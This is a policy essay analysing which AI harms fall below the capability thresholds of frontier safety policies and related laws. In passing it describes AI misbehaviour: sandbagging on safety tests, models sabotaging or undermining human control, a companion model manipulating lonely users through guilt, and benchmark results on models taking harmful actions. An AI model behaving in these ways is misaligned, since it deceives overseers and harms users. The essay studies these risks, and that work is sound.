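# Harms Below the Dangerous-Capability Thresholds of Frontier AI Safety Policies

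## What capability thresholds measure and which harms sit below them

A frontier safety policy sets out how an AI developer will check its most capable models for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each have one. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, counted twelve companies with such a policy in December 2025. The policies mostly concern very large disasters, such as an attack with a biological weapon or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Nine of the twelve use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model could contribute to such a disaster and the developer must add safeguards.

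AI systems also cause smaller or slower harms. A hiring tool may reject qualified applicants because of their names, and a chatbot may talk a lonely customer into a purchase. Neither requires a model that could help someone build a weapon. Sub-threshold harm is harm from an AI system that has crossed no capability threshold relevant to that harm. A model can cross its developer's threshold for biological weapons and still be below any threshold for manipulation. The safeguards required for biological weapons, such as a filter on questions about pathogens, would not prevent the model from pressuring customers to buy.

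### The if-then rule

*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024), a primer by Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, gives the general rule: "If an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place." If the mitigations are not ready, the developer delays the model. Karnofsky works through one example at length, and its parts recur in most of the policies.

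The case begins with a threat model, an account of how an AI model could lead to a disaster. In Karnofsky's, a chatbot could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons, so that many more people could make such weapons. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its report *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes two ways developers arrive at threat models. Some analysts start from a catastrophe and ask how AI might enable it, while others start from something a model can do and ask what its misuse could lead to.

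The threat model determines the threshold, which Karnofsky calls a tripwire. Here it is the ability to advise a malicious person so well that they have a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. Developers then have to find out whether a model is near this threshold, which is the hard part. Ideally, evaluators would ask novices with basic equipment to build the weapon, and compare those who had the model with those who didn't. Nobody can run that experiment, so evaluators set laboratory tasks with harmless stand-ins or, far more often, ask the model questions about chemistry and biology. These tests are easier than the real task, so a low score is good evidence that the model is far from the tripwire, but a high score is much weaker evidence that it is close. Some developers therefore act early, when the tests suggest that a model is close to the threshold.

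Under Karnofsky's rule, once a model reaches the tripwire, the developer must release it only in ways that stop a determined user from extracting the dangerous advice. The developer must also protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, because a thief who has them can remove the model's refusals. According to the Frontier Model Forum, most policies then require a judgment about whether the safeguards have reduced the remaining risk enough to go ahead.

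The rule does not cover models that have not reached the tripwire. Karnofsky left them out deliberately, to contain one danger without burdening models that do not pose it. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) explicitly treats a model that reaches none of its levels as an acceptable risk for development and release. That finding covers only the severe and significant risks within the framework's scope, and Google leaves other risks to its other practices. Still, showing that a model lacks certain abilities is narrower than showing that it will not do harm, and Google has shown only the first.

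### Where the design came from

Much of the reasoning behind capability thresholds appeared in May 2023 in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), written by researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes. The paper argued that developers should test general-purpose models for dangerous capabilities before training or releasing them further. It noted that tests already existed for gender and racial bias, toxicity and truthfulness, and proposed adding tests for much larger harms. It used "extreme" to mean damage on the order of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, or a comparable disruption of social and political order.

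They also set aside two groups of risks, though they called both important. The first was structural risk. Tests of a model reveal less about this risk because it depends especially heavily on how AI interacts with social, political and economic forces outside the model. The second was the risk from models that do important tasks badly, for which they thought existing tests of accuracy and robustness would work best. The design therefore left out a good part of what now sits below the thresholds before any company had adopted it.

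Companies took it up within months. Anthropic (2026) dates the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy to September 19, 2023. A week later, METR, then named ARC Evals, published a general statement of the idea, *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). Anthropic credited METR with originating the idea, and METR credited much of the intellectual content to Paul Christiano, one of Shevlane's co-authors. METR proposed that a policy specify the limits of what a developer can safely handle, the protections it needs, the tests that give early warning, the response if a model passes the limits (including a pause), and some way for outsiders to check. It did not intend these policies as a substitute for regulation. OpenAI published a beta version of its own framework later that year.

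In May 2024, sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish frameworks of this kind. The UK government's press release on the agreement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), records a pledge to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards cannot keep risks below the thresholds. Four more companies joined later. Similar frameworks have since entered law and official guidance. METR reports that California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk, and that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for risk tiers defined by model capabilities.

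Anthropic, the first company to adopt the if-then rule, has since loosened the "then" half. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe a February 2026 rewrite that dropped the company's commitment to pause and recast some future safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic kept its existing protections and added regular public risk reports. The "if" half has changed less. The rewrite revised the risk categories and thresholds, but Anthropic still ties particular duties to what a model can do.

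### Capability and propensity, model and system

A capability threshold concerns what a model can do at its best. Good evaluators use skilled prompting, extra training and added tools to elicit that performance, because a determined attacker would do the same. Propensity is how often a model behaves in a certain way in use. Shevlane and colleagues wanted developers to measure both, but they based their rule of thumb for danger on capability. They advised treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would suffice for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it pursues goals its developer did not intend. This assumes the worst about propensity, which is reasonable for weapons because even one successful use is unacceptable.

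For everyday harms, how often a model behaves badly matters more than whether it can. An assistant that gives reckless financial advice in one of every 10,000 conversations would give it 10,000 times a day across 100 million daily conversations. A capability test would show that the model can give such advice, which far weaker models could already do. Newer rules do give some weight to propensity, a model's tendency to behave in a given way. The European code lets developers add it to their risk tiers, and Google considers it when judging what risk remains from models that could speed up AI research or act against their operators' wishes. In both cases, propensity supplements a framework based on capability.

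The other distinction is between a model, the trained network, and a system, the product around it with its interface, data, users and rules. Shevlane and colleagues recommended testing models both alone and with the tools and filters of a finished product. Google likewise tests with "scaffolding", software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps. These additions show how much more a model could do inside a product, but they do not show who is in an employer's pool of applicants, how old an app's users are, or whether a clerk reads the output before acting on it. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) includes deployment context among the things a threshold could measure, and concludes that not all thresholds should be model-based.

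Trustworthy-AI frameworks are guidelines and standards that list properties an AI system should have in the setting where it is used, such as fairness, privacy and transparency. An expert group of the European Commission, the OECD and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology had all issued one before the first frontier safety policy appeared. Broadly, the listed properties are meant for all AI systems, regardless of capability. These frameworks are easy to confuse with frontier safety policies, partly because officials use the same words for both. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), for example, presents the Seoul promises, which concern severe risks, as a step toward "safe and trustworthy AI".

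### Five kinds of harm

Bias here means treating people worse because they belong to a group, when nothing about the task justifies it. For example, an employer's software might rank an applicant with a foreign-sounding name below another applicant with the same record.

A system violates someone's privacy when it reveals, infers or passes on their personal information against their reasonable expectations. For example, a user uploads a stranger's holiday photos to a chatbot, asks where the stranger lives, and gets the name of a street.

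Harmful manipulation means changing people's beliefs or behavior in ways that bypass or exploit their judgment and harm them or society. Even a moderately capable model can manipulate some people some of the time. For example, an online shop's assistant might tell a hesitant customer that only two coats are left when the warehouse is full of them.

Cumulative harm builds up from many events that are each too small to count as severe. For example, members of a web forum might help one another with home repairs for years, then start asking a chatbot instead. Each member gets a quick, good answer, and no single conversation does any damage. But eventually nobody posts, the experienced members leave, and people lose a public place to work out new problems.

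Deployment-context harm depends on where a system is used, who uses it and on whom. A summarizing tool that drops a date from sales meeting notes causes a little annoyance. If the same tool drops a date from a claimant's file in an office that handles disability payments, the claimant's payments stop.

A single case can belong to several of the five kinds. The hiring software is biased, for example, but the harm also depends on an employer having put it in charge of a shortlist. All five kinds fit poorly with the features that, according to the Frontier Model Forum, make a risk suitable for a frontier policy: the model adds danger beyond what existing tools allow, the damage could be severe and widespread, a credible path leads to it, and it could arrive suddenly or prove irreversible. Cumulative harm is a difficult case because it may become very widespread, but only slowly, so a test for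 sudden catastrophe would detect little at any point.

### Four ways of being below a threshold

To call a harm "below the thresholds" can mean four different things, and each would need a different remedy.

In the simplest case, a threshold exists for the harm but the model has not reached it. Google, for example, has a threshold for harmful manipulation. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) describe it in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* as the ability to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts", where severe harm could reasonably result. The shop assistant that invents a shortage falls far short of that. In April 2026 Google added lower levels for less extreme risks, but only for weapons of mass destruction and for AI research and misalignment, so manipulation still has no level below the severe one. A developer could close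 this kind of gap by adding a lower level.

Some developers name or assess a domain without setting a capability threshold for it. Anthropic's policy before 2026 did this with cyber operations, which Williams and Freund note were under "active assessment" and not among its formal categories. Cohere's framework covers outputs that lead to illegal discrimination, and NVIDIA's covers unlawful discrimination at scale as well as persuasion, but METR counts neither company among the nine with capability thresholds. NVIDIA grades risk partly by a model's intended use and autonomy, which may suit discrimination better than a threshold would. When a developer only assesses a domain, a worrying result does not necessarily oblige anyone to act.

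Some domains are missing from a policy altogether. METR's table of the threats that each of the twelve policies covers has no entry for privacy. A policy can also drop a domain it once covered. OpenAI's earlier framework graded models from "low" to "critical" and barred release above "medium". Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that recent models had reached "medium" for persuasion when OpenAI stopped evaluating that ability specifically, in April 2025. Those models had been one grade below the level that would have blocked their release. After the change, no persuasion threshold applied to the same models.

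The last possibility is that the harm does not depend on capability, in which case rewriting the thresholds does not help. Weak and strong models can both rank applicants unfairly, so no level of ability separates safe rankers from unsafe ones. In the disability payments case, the tool lost the date because it was not good enough, so a rule triggered by rising ability would miss the error. An office that wanted to catch it would have to test the tool on its own files. Many cases are mixed, especially in privacy. Working out a street from holiday photographs takes real skill, which a threshold could in principle track, but repeating a phone number from the training data takes almost none.

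## What frontier safety policies say they leave out

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each write that risks outside their frontier safety policies also matter, and each points to other rules for those risks. The companies differ in which risks they leave out and how fully they explain why. OpenAI explains the most, because it publishes the criteria a risk must meet before the company sets thresholds for it.

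### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of its frontier safety policy, covers severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI adds in a footnote that its safety work as a whole covers many smaller harms. OpenAI set a high threshold in this policy so that the most severe risks would get attention in proportion to their size.

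OpenAI "tracks" a capability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria, drawn partly from Meta's policy, so severity alone does not qualify a risk. Tracking means testing for the capability before releases and preparing safeguards.

- Plausible: it is possible to trace a path by which frontier AI would lead to severe harm.
- Measurable: evaluators can build or adopt tests of capabilities that closely track the potential for that harm.
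- Severe: at least one plausible threat model ends in severe harm as OpenAI defines it.
- Net new: nobody could bring about the outcome as described with existing tools, such as those of 2021, and without frontier AI.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the severe harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to repair it.

Three areas qualify: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own improvement. In its threshold for biological weapons, OpenAI judges what is "net new" by considering how much a model helps a novice compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021.

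Below its tracked areas, OpenAI lists research categories, which are capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but do not yet meet the criteria for tracking. OpenAI promises to develop threat models and tests for them. The five current categories include nuclear and radiological weapons, and "sandbagging", in which a model performs differently on a safety test than it would in real use.

Some of the criteria exclude less than their names suggest. OpenAI's "net new" criterion may still cover kinds of harm that existed before AI, such as propaganda, prejudice and snooping, because it asks whether anyone could have produced the outcome "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost". In 2021, one person with a few hundred dollars could not have held a million separate political conversations, each fitted to the listener, so that might count as new even though governments could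 already run propaganda campaigns.

OpenAI also does not require severe harm to come from one event. If a biased hiring tool cost ten million applicants $20,000 each in lost pay, the total would be $200 billion, which arguably meets the definition. The harm would more likely fail the test of being instantaneous or irremediable, because the losses would build up over years and employers or courts could remedy some of them.

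The policy also places few requirements on smaller models. OpenAI applies it to releases that could plausibly reach a threshold whose risks existing safeguards do not already address. A smaller or compressed version of a model that was below the thresholds ordinarily needs no further safety measures. This is reasonable for weapons risks, since such a version is unlikely to provide more information about pathogens than the original, but less clearly so for biased or careless answers, which could well get worse.

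### The five kinds of harm against the criteria

Of the harms in the table below, OpenAI has published a judgment only on persuasion. The other entries apply OpenAI's wording independently and are not the company's view. For several of them, the opposite answer would also be reasonable.

| Kind of harm | Plausible | Measurable | Severe | Net new | Instantaneous or irremediable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
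| Bias | Doubtful: the path runs through millions of small losses | No: tests show how often a system is unfair, not what it is able to do | Only in total | Mostly no: people and older software did the same | Mostly no: an employer can reopen a decision |
| Privacy violations | Doubtful, except where the exposed people face violence | Partly: testers can measure skill at identifying strangers | Rarely: exposure alone is neither an injury nor an economic loss | Partly: identifying a stranger has become much cheaper | Often yes: nobody can recall a leaked address |
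| Harmful manipulation | Yes, for the largest campaigns | Partly: experiments measure changed opinions, not the damage that follows | Only for the largest campaigns | Arguable: it depends on scale and cost | Mostly no, though an election is hard to rerun |
| Cumulative harm | Arguable | No: the damage appears only after long use by many people | Possibly, in total | Varies | Not instantaneous, but sometimes irremediable |
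| Deployment-context harm | Yes, in a few settings | No: the same model is harmless in one office and harmful in another | Rarely | Mostly no: older software made similar errors | Varies: back pay repairs a missed payment, but nothing repairs a death |

No kind of harm clearly meets all five criteria. "Measurable" is the hardest to meet, because OpenAI means measurable by tests of capability. Researchers can measure bias well, for example by giving a system pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name, but the result is a rate of unfair treatment, not an ability that grows until it becomes dangerous. Deployment-context harm is even harder to measure this way, because a test of the model alone cannot show which office will use it or what its staff will do with the output.

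Manipulation comes closest to meeting the criteria. Analysts can describe how a large election-interference campaign would cause harm, its cost might make it a new risk, and its effects might be irreversible after the vote. It is less clear whether the harm is severe enough or can be measured. Even when experiments find that a chatbot shifts people's opinions, changed answers on a questionnaire do not show harm comparable to thousands of injuries.

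The severity of harms in the privacy row depends heavily on who is using the system. A user who finds out where a stranger lives does real harm, but far below OpenAI's threshold. A government that used a model to identify thousands of protesters from photographs, and then imprisoned and beat them, could reach it. The severity would come mostly from the government's actions, with the model making the search quick and cheap.

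A harm can fail a criterion and still be serious. The criteria identify dangers that a company must prepare for before the first case, because the first case could kill thousands of people. If a harm is slow and repairable, a company can in principle watch for it and correct it. The five criteria do not require OpenAI to watch for such harms, so whether it does depends on the company's other rules.

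### How persuasion left OpenAI's policy

OpenAI gives two reasons for removing persuasion from its policy in April 2025. The policy is for risks that meet its definition of severe harm, and persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". OpenAI also believes that many of the problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level", such as laws and technical standards for showing where content came from.

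OpenAI does not say which criterion persuasion fails. Better experiments could bring it back if it was dropped because it is hard to measure, but no experiment on a model would change the decision if the reason was that the harm is slow and repairable. The research categories would have been a natural place for a danger that is hard to measure. In the same revision, OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons there, explaining that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside classified settings, but it did not move persuasion there.

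OpenAI most likely removed its persuasion threshold because it thinks other tools suit persuasion better. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) lists the company's published rules for how its models should behave, limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse, including covert influence operations. Unlike a threshold, these tools can apply to a model of any ability, which is a clear advantage. But they do not replace the rule OpenAI removed, which tied the decision to release a model to the result of a persuasion test.

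OpenAI dropped the grades "low" and "medium" from every category at the same time, because it had not used them in running the framework. That reason is fair if grades serve only to trigger safeguards, but they also gave outsiders a sign that an ability was rising. For persuasion, outsiders lost that sign along with the threshold.

The policy still covers persuasion in one place, the research category for long-range autonomy. This category covers a model that could carry out something like a cyberattack by itself, including "successful social engineering attacks when needed". Social engineering means tricking people into giving up access or information. The policy therefore covers a model's skill at deceiving people when it is a step towards another disaster, but not when the deception is itself the harm.

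### Google's threshold for severe manipulation

Google kept its threshold for manipulation, which covers models that can substantially change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes settings. To meet it, a model must be likely to cause additional harm "at severe scale" compared with a world without generative AI. This test is easier to meet than OpenAI's "net new" test, because the model only has to add to the expected harm, not make something previously impossible possible. Google calls the threshold exploratory and warns that it may change substantially.

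Google does not give a number for how much harm counts as severe. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, grades nine AI companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The index notes that Google distinguishes severe harm from "significant but not severe" harm without describing either in detail. Nobody outside the company can therefore work out how many people a manipulative model would have to affect, or how badly, for the harm to count as severe.

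Google also places manipulation under misuse, meaning that a "threat actor" uses a model's abilities to cause harm. That description fits a foreign government or a gang of fraudsters, but it is a poor fit for a companion app whose model has learned, without anyone planning it, to keep lonely users talking by making them feel guilty. Google's levels for AI research and misalignment would not obviously include the app either, because they concern models that could speed up AI development or undermine human control.

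Google and OpenAI treat the speed of a harm differently. Google says that harm from manipulation would arrive more slowly than some other harms and that society has ways to defend itself. It cites both as reasons against very costly protection for the model's weights, and recommends the same level of security for manipulation as for biological weapons and cyberattacks. Under OpenAI's criteria, a harm that is both slow and repairable gets no threshold.

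The weakest part of Google's design is the lack of a lower level for manipulation. Google accepts a model that reaches none of its levels because such a model should lack the abilities needed to contribute substantially to "significant or severe risk scenarios". This reasoning holds for biological weapons, which have one level for significant harm and a higher one for severe harm. Manipulation has only the higher level, so a model could be good enough to help with significant manipulation, reach no level, and still count as acceptable. Cyberattacks also have no lower level, so the gap does not reflect a special lack of interest in manipulation. Google writes that it may add lower levels for more risks as its threat modeling develops.

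Google limits the framework's scope to severe risks from "high-impact capabilities". This makes its position on bias and privacy coherent, because the framework never claims to assess them. Its position on moderately severe manipulation is less coherent, because Google claims to have dealt with significant risks as well as severe ones.

### Anthropic's narrower scope

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has the narrowest definition of the three. Version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe potential harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". A disaster that killed several thousand people would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, but might not meet Anthropic's definition of catastrophic risk.

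Anthropic is also the most direct about what it leaves out. It writes that catastrophic risks "are not the only risks we consider important", and that its usage policy and its research on societal impacts address other concerns. It prefers to keep its safety policy focused on its highest-priority risks rather than make it comprehensive. Where the law requires more, Anthropic addresses those requirements in separate documents.

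Anthropic's policy has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one for known kinds and one for new kinds. The third concerns AI systems that could sabotage important work in ways that make a later global catastrophe more likely. The fourth concerns AI that automates or dramatically speeds up research in fields such as weapons development and AI itself. Manipulation and cyberattacks have no threshold. Anthropic regards cyberattacks as dangerous, so the lack of a threshold is weak evidence that the company takes a risk less seriously.

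The entry on sabotage does mention manipulation. Anthropic suggests there that developers may need evidence that their models have no propensity "to deceive, manipulate, or sabotage users". This evidence is meant to show that a model will not work secretly against the people in charge of it. A model talking customers into bad purchases would be a worrying sign, but the threshold is not meant to prevent that harm.

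Anthropic's sabotage threshold applies to systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets, as well as a moderate capacity for independent action and subterfuge. Because the threshold depends partly on use, Anthropic heads its list "capability or usage threshold". A frontier policy can therefore take account of where a system works and how much people trust it, which are the factors that deployment-context harm depends on. Anthropic considers these factors only for catastrophic harm, and expects the threshold to apply first inside AI companies and later in places such as governments. A benefits office that lost track of claimants' payments would not be a high-stakes setting in Anthropic's sense, although the stakes would be high for the claimants.

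### NVIDIA and Cohere name discrimination

In METR's comparison of twelve policies, only NVIDIA and Cohere list discrimination as a threat, and only NVIDIA and Google list persuasion or manipulation. METR says that NVIDIA and Cohere emphasize risks in particular domains and do not focus solely on catastrophe.

Both companies' policies cover only unlawful discrimination, so unfair but lawful treatment does not count. This gives them a standard that courts and legislatures have already worked out, which a capability threshold cannot provide. However, the same output may be covered in one country and not in another. NVIDIA narrows its entry further, to discrimination "at-scale".

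It is less clear what either company would do if it found discrimination. According to METR, neither policy sets conditions for halting a release or specifies when or how often to run evaluations. NVIDIA's does set conditions for halting development. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, scored twelve policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere, whose policy is one of the two that name discrimination, to 34 percent for Anthropic, whose policy does not name it. None of these examples combines a wide scope with firm commitments.

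NVIDIA and Cohere include discrimination in their frontier policies, so such policies can cover more than catastrophes. Most developers have chosen to cover only catastrophes, and that choice follows from how they define severe harm.

### A single incident: California's law

Some governments now require such policies, so legal definitions influence what companies cover. California's Senate Bill 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. As the Future of Life Institute quotes it, a risk is catastrophic if a frontier model could materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than fifty people, or to more than one billion dollars in property damage or loss. The harm must come from "a single incident", and the model must have done one of the things the law lists. The institute cites New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 alongside the same definition.

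Fifty-one deaths would meet California's threshold, compared with thousands for OpenAI's, and California's financial threshold is hundreds of times lower. But the words "single incident" in California's definition exclude most cumulative harm, however large. If a biased hiring tool cost 100,000 applicants $20,000 each, the total would be $2 billion, twice California's financial threshold. The tool would probably still fall outside the definition, because each rejection is a separate event and lost wages are not obviously damage to property.

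Manipulation fits the California definition poorly for the same reasons. A campaign that changed the result of an election might injure nobody and destroy no property. Other laws may well apply to the campaign or the hiring tool, but SB 53 does not require developers to plan for either.

The penalties may also give companies a reason to keep their frameworks narrow. Stelling and colleagues report that a developer can be fined up to one million dollars for each violation of its own framework, though what counts as a violation is still unclear. A company that added a promise about discrimination to its framework would take on a legal risk that it could avoid by making the promise elsewhere.

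### Manipulation returns through the European code

European rules, by contrast, have widened the scope. The European Union's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", and a code of practice gives them a way to show that they comply. The code names four systemic risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation. A developer that follows the code must therefore address manipulation even if its voluntary policy leaves it out.

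OpenAI now covers manipulation in a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and Europe and exists alongside its older policy. The framework defines manipulation as "the strategic distortion of human behavior" and gives influence operations and election interference as examples. Manipulation did not fit the older policy's criteria. OpenAI brought it back more because of the law than because its criteria changed, since it wrote the framework to meet "baseline legal requirements".

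OpenAI covers manipulation in less detail than the other three risks, however. It describes three tiers of increasing ability, with examples, for each of the others, but none for manipulation, even though the text there refers to "this risk tier". It estimates how severe and how likely the other risks are, but writes that it is still in the early stages of developing an approach for manipulation. It also doubts that testing a model before release is the right method, and suggests that system-level measures, such as monitoring after release, may address manipulation best.

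There is a good argument for relying on monitoring, because an influence operation involves many accounts, repeated themes and a particular audience, and a company can look for those signs in real use. A test before release shows only that a model can write persuasive messages, which nearly all current models can do. But a company that monitors still has to decide what to do as models become more persuasive. OpenAI could monitor its products and also say in advance what level of persuasive ability would call for stronger measures, as it does for cyberattacks.

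The European code probably does not allow a developer to leave the tiers out, judging by the passage that METR quotes. For each systemic risk it identifies, a developer must define measurable tiers in terms of what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. OpenAI identifies manipulation as a systemic risk but publishes no such tier for it.

OpenAI may still be complying with the code. Its document is a public summary of a fuller framework, which may contain tiers that the summary omits. Another provision of the code might exempt risks for which tiers are unsuitable, although an exemption for one of the four risks that the code names would be surprising.

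Anthropic's framework suggests that it is at least possible to write tiers for manipulation. In December 2025, Anthropic announced a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet SB 53 and other legal requirements. The announcement listed cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage and loss of control, but not manipulation. By July 2026, Anthropic's description of the framework included manipulation. According to the Future of Life Institute, the March 2026 version has two manipulation tiers, which Anthropic treats as exploratory. One covers a model that helps build the infrastructure for a campaign, and the other covers a model that can run a campaign by itself and adapt its techniques during it.

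Anthropic, like OpenAI, now has a voluntary policy with no threshold for manipulation and a legal document that covers manipulation. Both companies' legal documents describe manipulation mainly in terms of campaigns, so they don't cover an assistant that pressures one customer at a time unless someone can show that the effects add up to a systemic risk.

### Fundamental rights in the European code

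The European approach could in principle cover bias and privacy too. The code's stated aim includes a high level of protection for fundamental rights, which under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights include the protection of personal data and freedom from discrimination. METR's (2025) example of the kind of framework the code requires counts a risk as systemic if it could foreseeably cause large-scale damage to people's health, safety, security or fundamental rights, or to society as a whole. Unlike the California definition, this one does not require the damage to come from a single incident. A model that led thousands of employers to reject qualified applicants could plausibly cause large-scale harm to fundamental rights.

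In practice, though, a developer would have to make that connection itself. The four named risks don't include discrimination or loss of privacy. In METR's example, the developer assesses the four and then looks for others. OpenAI's document covers only the four. Anthropic's does too, as the Future of Life Institute describes it. Naming a risk seems to matter a great deal, because both companies have written something about manipulation, which the code names, but neither has added a category for rights that the code protects only in general terms.

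### Outside assessments of scope

Stelling and colleagues find a similar pattern across the industry. The median policy scored 18 percent overall and 16 percent for identifying risks. Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for unidentified risks, because their policies use fixed categories such as weapons and cyberattacks and do not describe a process for detecting new dangers. The researchers estimate that a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 percent, so companies could fix much of the weakness by copying practices already in use.

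The finding matters more for some sub-threshold harms than for others. Bias and privacy violations are already well researched, so developers do not need a special process to discover them. Cumulative harms, such as the loss of a web forum or a gradual change in how people learn to write, may become visible only after years of use, and a company that assesses only fixed categories has no particular reason to look for them. The researchers acknowledge that the scores reflect what companies promise in writing, not what they do. Google, for instance, writes that it continues to assess whether other areas could produce significant or severe risks, but an outsider cannot tell from that sentence how thoroughly it does so.

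The Future of Life Institute credits Google for adding manipulation to its framework, but its main advice to the leading companies is to make their thresholds measurable and restore the pause commitments they have weakened. Its key recommendations do not include adding discrimination or privacy to frontier policies. The institute grades user privacy and performance on general safety tests under a separate heading, "current harms", where Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-.

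## Why a capability threshold misses some harms: the theoretical arguments

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google chose to keep their frontier safety policies narrow. A company that wanted a wider policy would still have trouble writing capability thresholds for bias or slow social damage, because these harms depend only loosely on what a model can do. They depend more on how many people use it, how it tends to behave, where it is deployed and what other companies' systems are doing. Many of these harms also existed before AI, so any test that requires a danger to be new would exclude them.

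### Small harms at high volume

Suppose a shopping assistant recommends products that cost $2 more than equally good ones. Few customers would notice, and no single loss would be severe. But if people make 50 million purchases a year with the assistant's help, they lose $100 million in total. A capability test of the model would give the same result if they made only a thousand purchases, because it doesn't measure how much people use the assistant.

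Copies of one model tend to repeat the same mistake everywhere, while human salespeople who give bad advice make different mistakes, which partly cancel out. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) compares one bad driver with a fleet of autonomous vehicles that all take unsafe actions because of the same software flaw. A rule for this kind of harm would have to be based on the number of users or decisions, which a developer can only guess before launch.

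### Behavior that does not follow ability

The if-then rule works best when danger grows with ability, as it roughly does for advice on building weapons. But biased or reckless answers depend on a model's propensity to give them, which may rise, fall or stay the same as the model becomes more capable. If it falls, a capability threshold would trigger safeguards when they are less needed.

Several tests suggest that the link between a model's capability and its behavior is weak. *PropensityBench* (2025) measured harmful tendencies in models that act through software tools and found them largely unrelated to general capability. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet both ranked high on capability, but Gemini was among the models most prone to harmful actions, and Claude was much less so. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) scored 15 newer models on human-rights scenarios and found a similar pattern. GPT-6.1-sol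 had the highest capability score by a wide margin but was barely safer than Kimi-K2.6, which scored more than one point lower on capability. Claude Opus 4.8 was more capable than Claude Sonnet 4.6 but had a slightly worse safety score.

There is also evidence that capability and propensity are linked. In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harms* (2025), models that performed better were more likely to take harmful actions when someone attacked the system. This may be partly because an able model carries out an attacker's plan more competently. According to the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), unsafe propensities tend to emerge unpredictably as models grow. Capability can therefore affect behavior, but too irregularly to serve as a measure of propensity, so developers need to measure propensity separately. Even then, tests like these cannot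 show how often models misbehave in real use.

### The same output in different settings

The NSF workshop's participants pointed out that a robot that spills water does more harm in the home of someone who needs assistance, who might slip on it, than in a laboratory. A capability threshold works well for outputs that are dangerous almost anywhere, such as instructions for making a pathogen, but badly for a strict diet plan, which may suit most of the people who ask for one and endanger a teenager with an eating disorder.

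*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 AI incidents involving children, found that most of the harm involved the setting, the institution, the design of the interaction or deliberate misuse. A model that passes every benchmark can still do severe harm in a school that has not configured it for children. The study cannot show how often this happens because it includes only recorded incidents. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) finds a related weakness in most safety tests, which use isolated prompts and do not account for who is asking or why.

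A developer can test a model in a few typical settings, but one model may be used in thousands of products. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) makes the general point that developers use capability as a proxy for risk, which shows that a harm is possible but often leaves out the outside conditions that determine how likely and serious it is.

### Harms that build on one another

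Harms can also make one another worse, rather than simply adding up as they do at high volume. Suppose ten chatbots from different developers each draw away 8 percent of the people who answer questions on a web forum. The forum could survive losing 8 percent of them but not 80 percent. Each developer could truthfully report that its chatbot had not destroyed the forum. Each frontier safety policy covers only one developer's models, so none covers the combined loss.

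Harm can also build up across one person's conversations. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes a hypothetical user who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic and plausible and would pass a safety check, but over many sessions the assistant learns which explanations the user accepts and keeps offering them, until the user finds it hard to consider any others. The paper presents this as an illustration, not as evidence that assistants do it.

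*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) explains that a check at launch could be misleading because the damage one bad answer can do depends on how readily the user accepts it. A new user may double-check an answer about a loan, but after a hundred good answers the same user may sign without checking. A developer may find at launch that no single answer can do much harm, but the amount of harm an answer can do will change as users come to trust the system.

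Li and colleagues give three reasons why such harms attract too little attention. No dramatic event makes people notice them. Their causes are hard to separate, since a person who becomes isolated while using a chatbot may be lonely because of it or may have turned to it out of loneliness. Measuring them also requires researchers to choose an outcome and follow people for a long time. These reasons don't show that long use is harmful. Li and colleagues cite research in which AI companions briefly reduced loneliness, and they want evaluators to name a specific bad outcome before calling a pattern of use unsafe.

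### Harms older than AI

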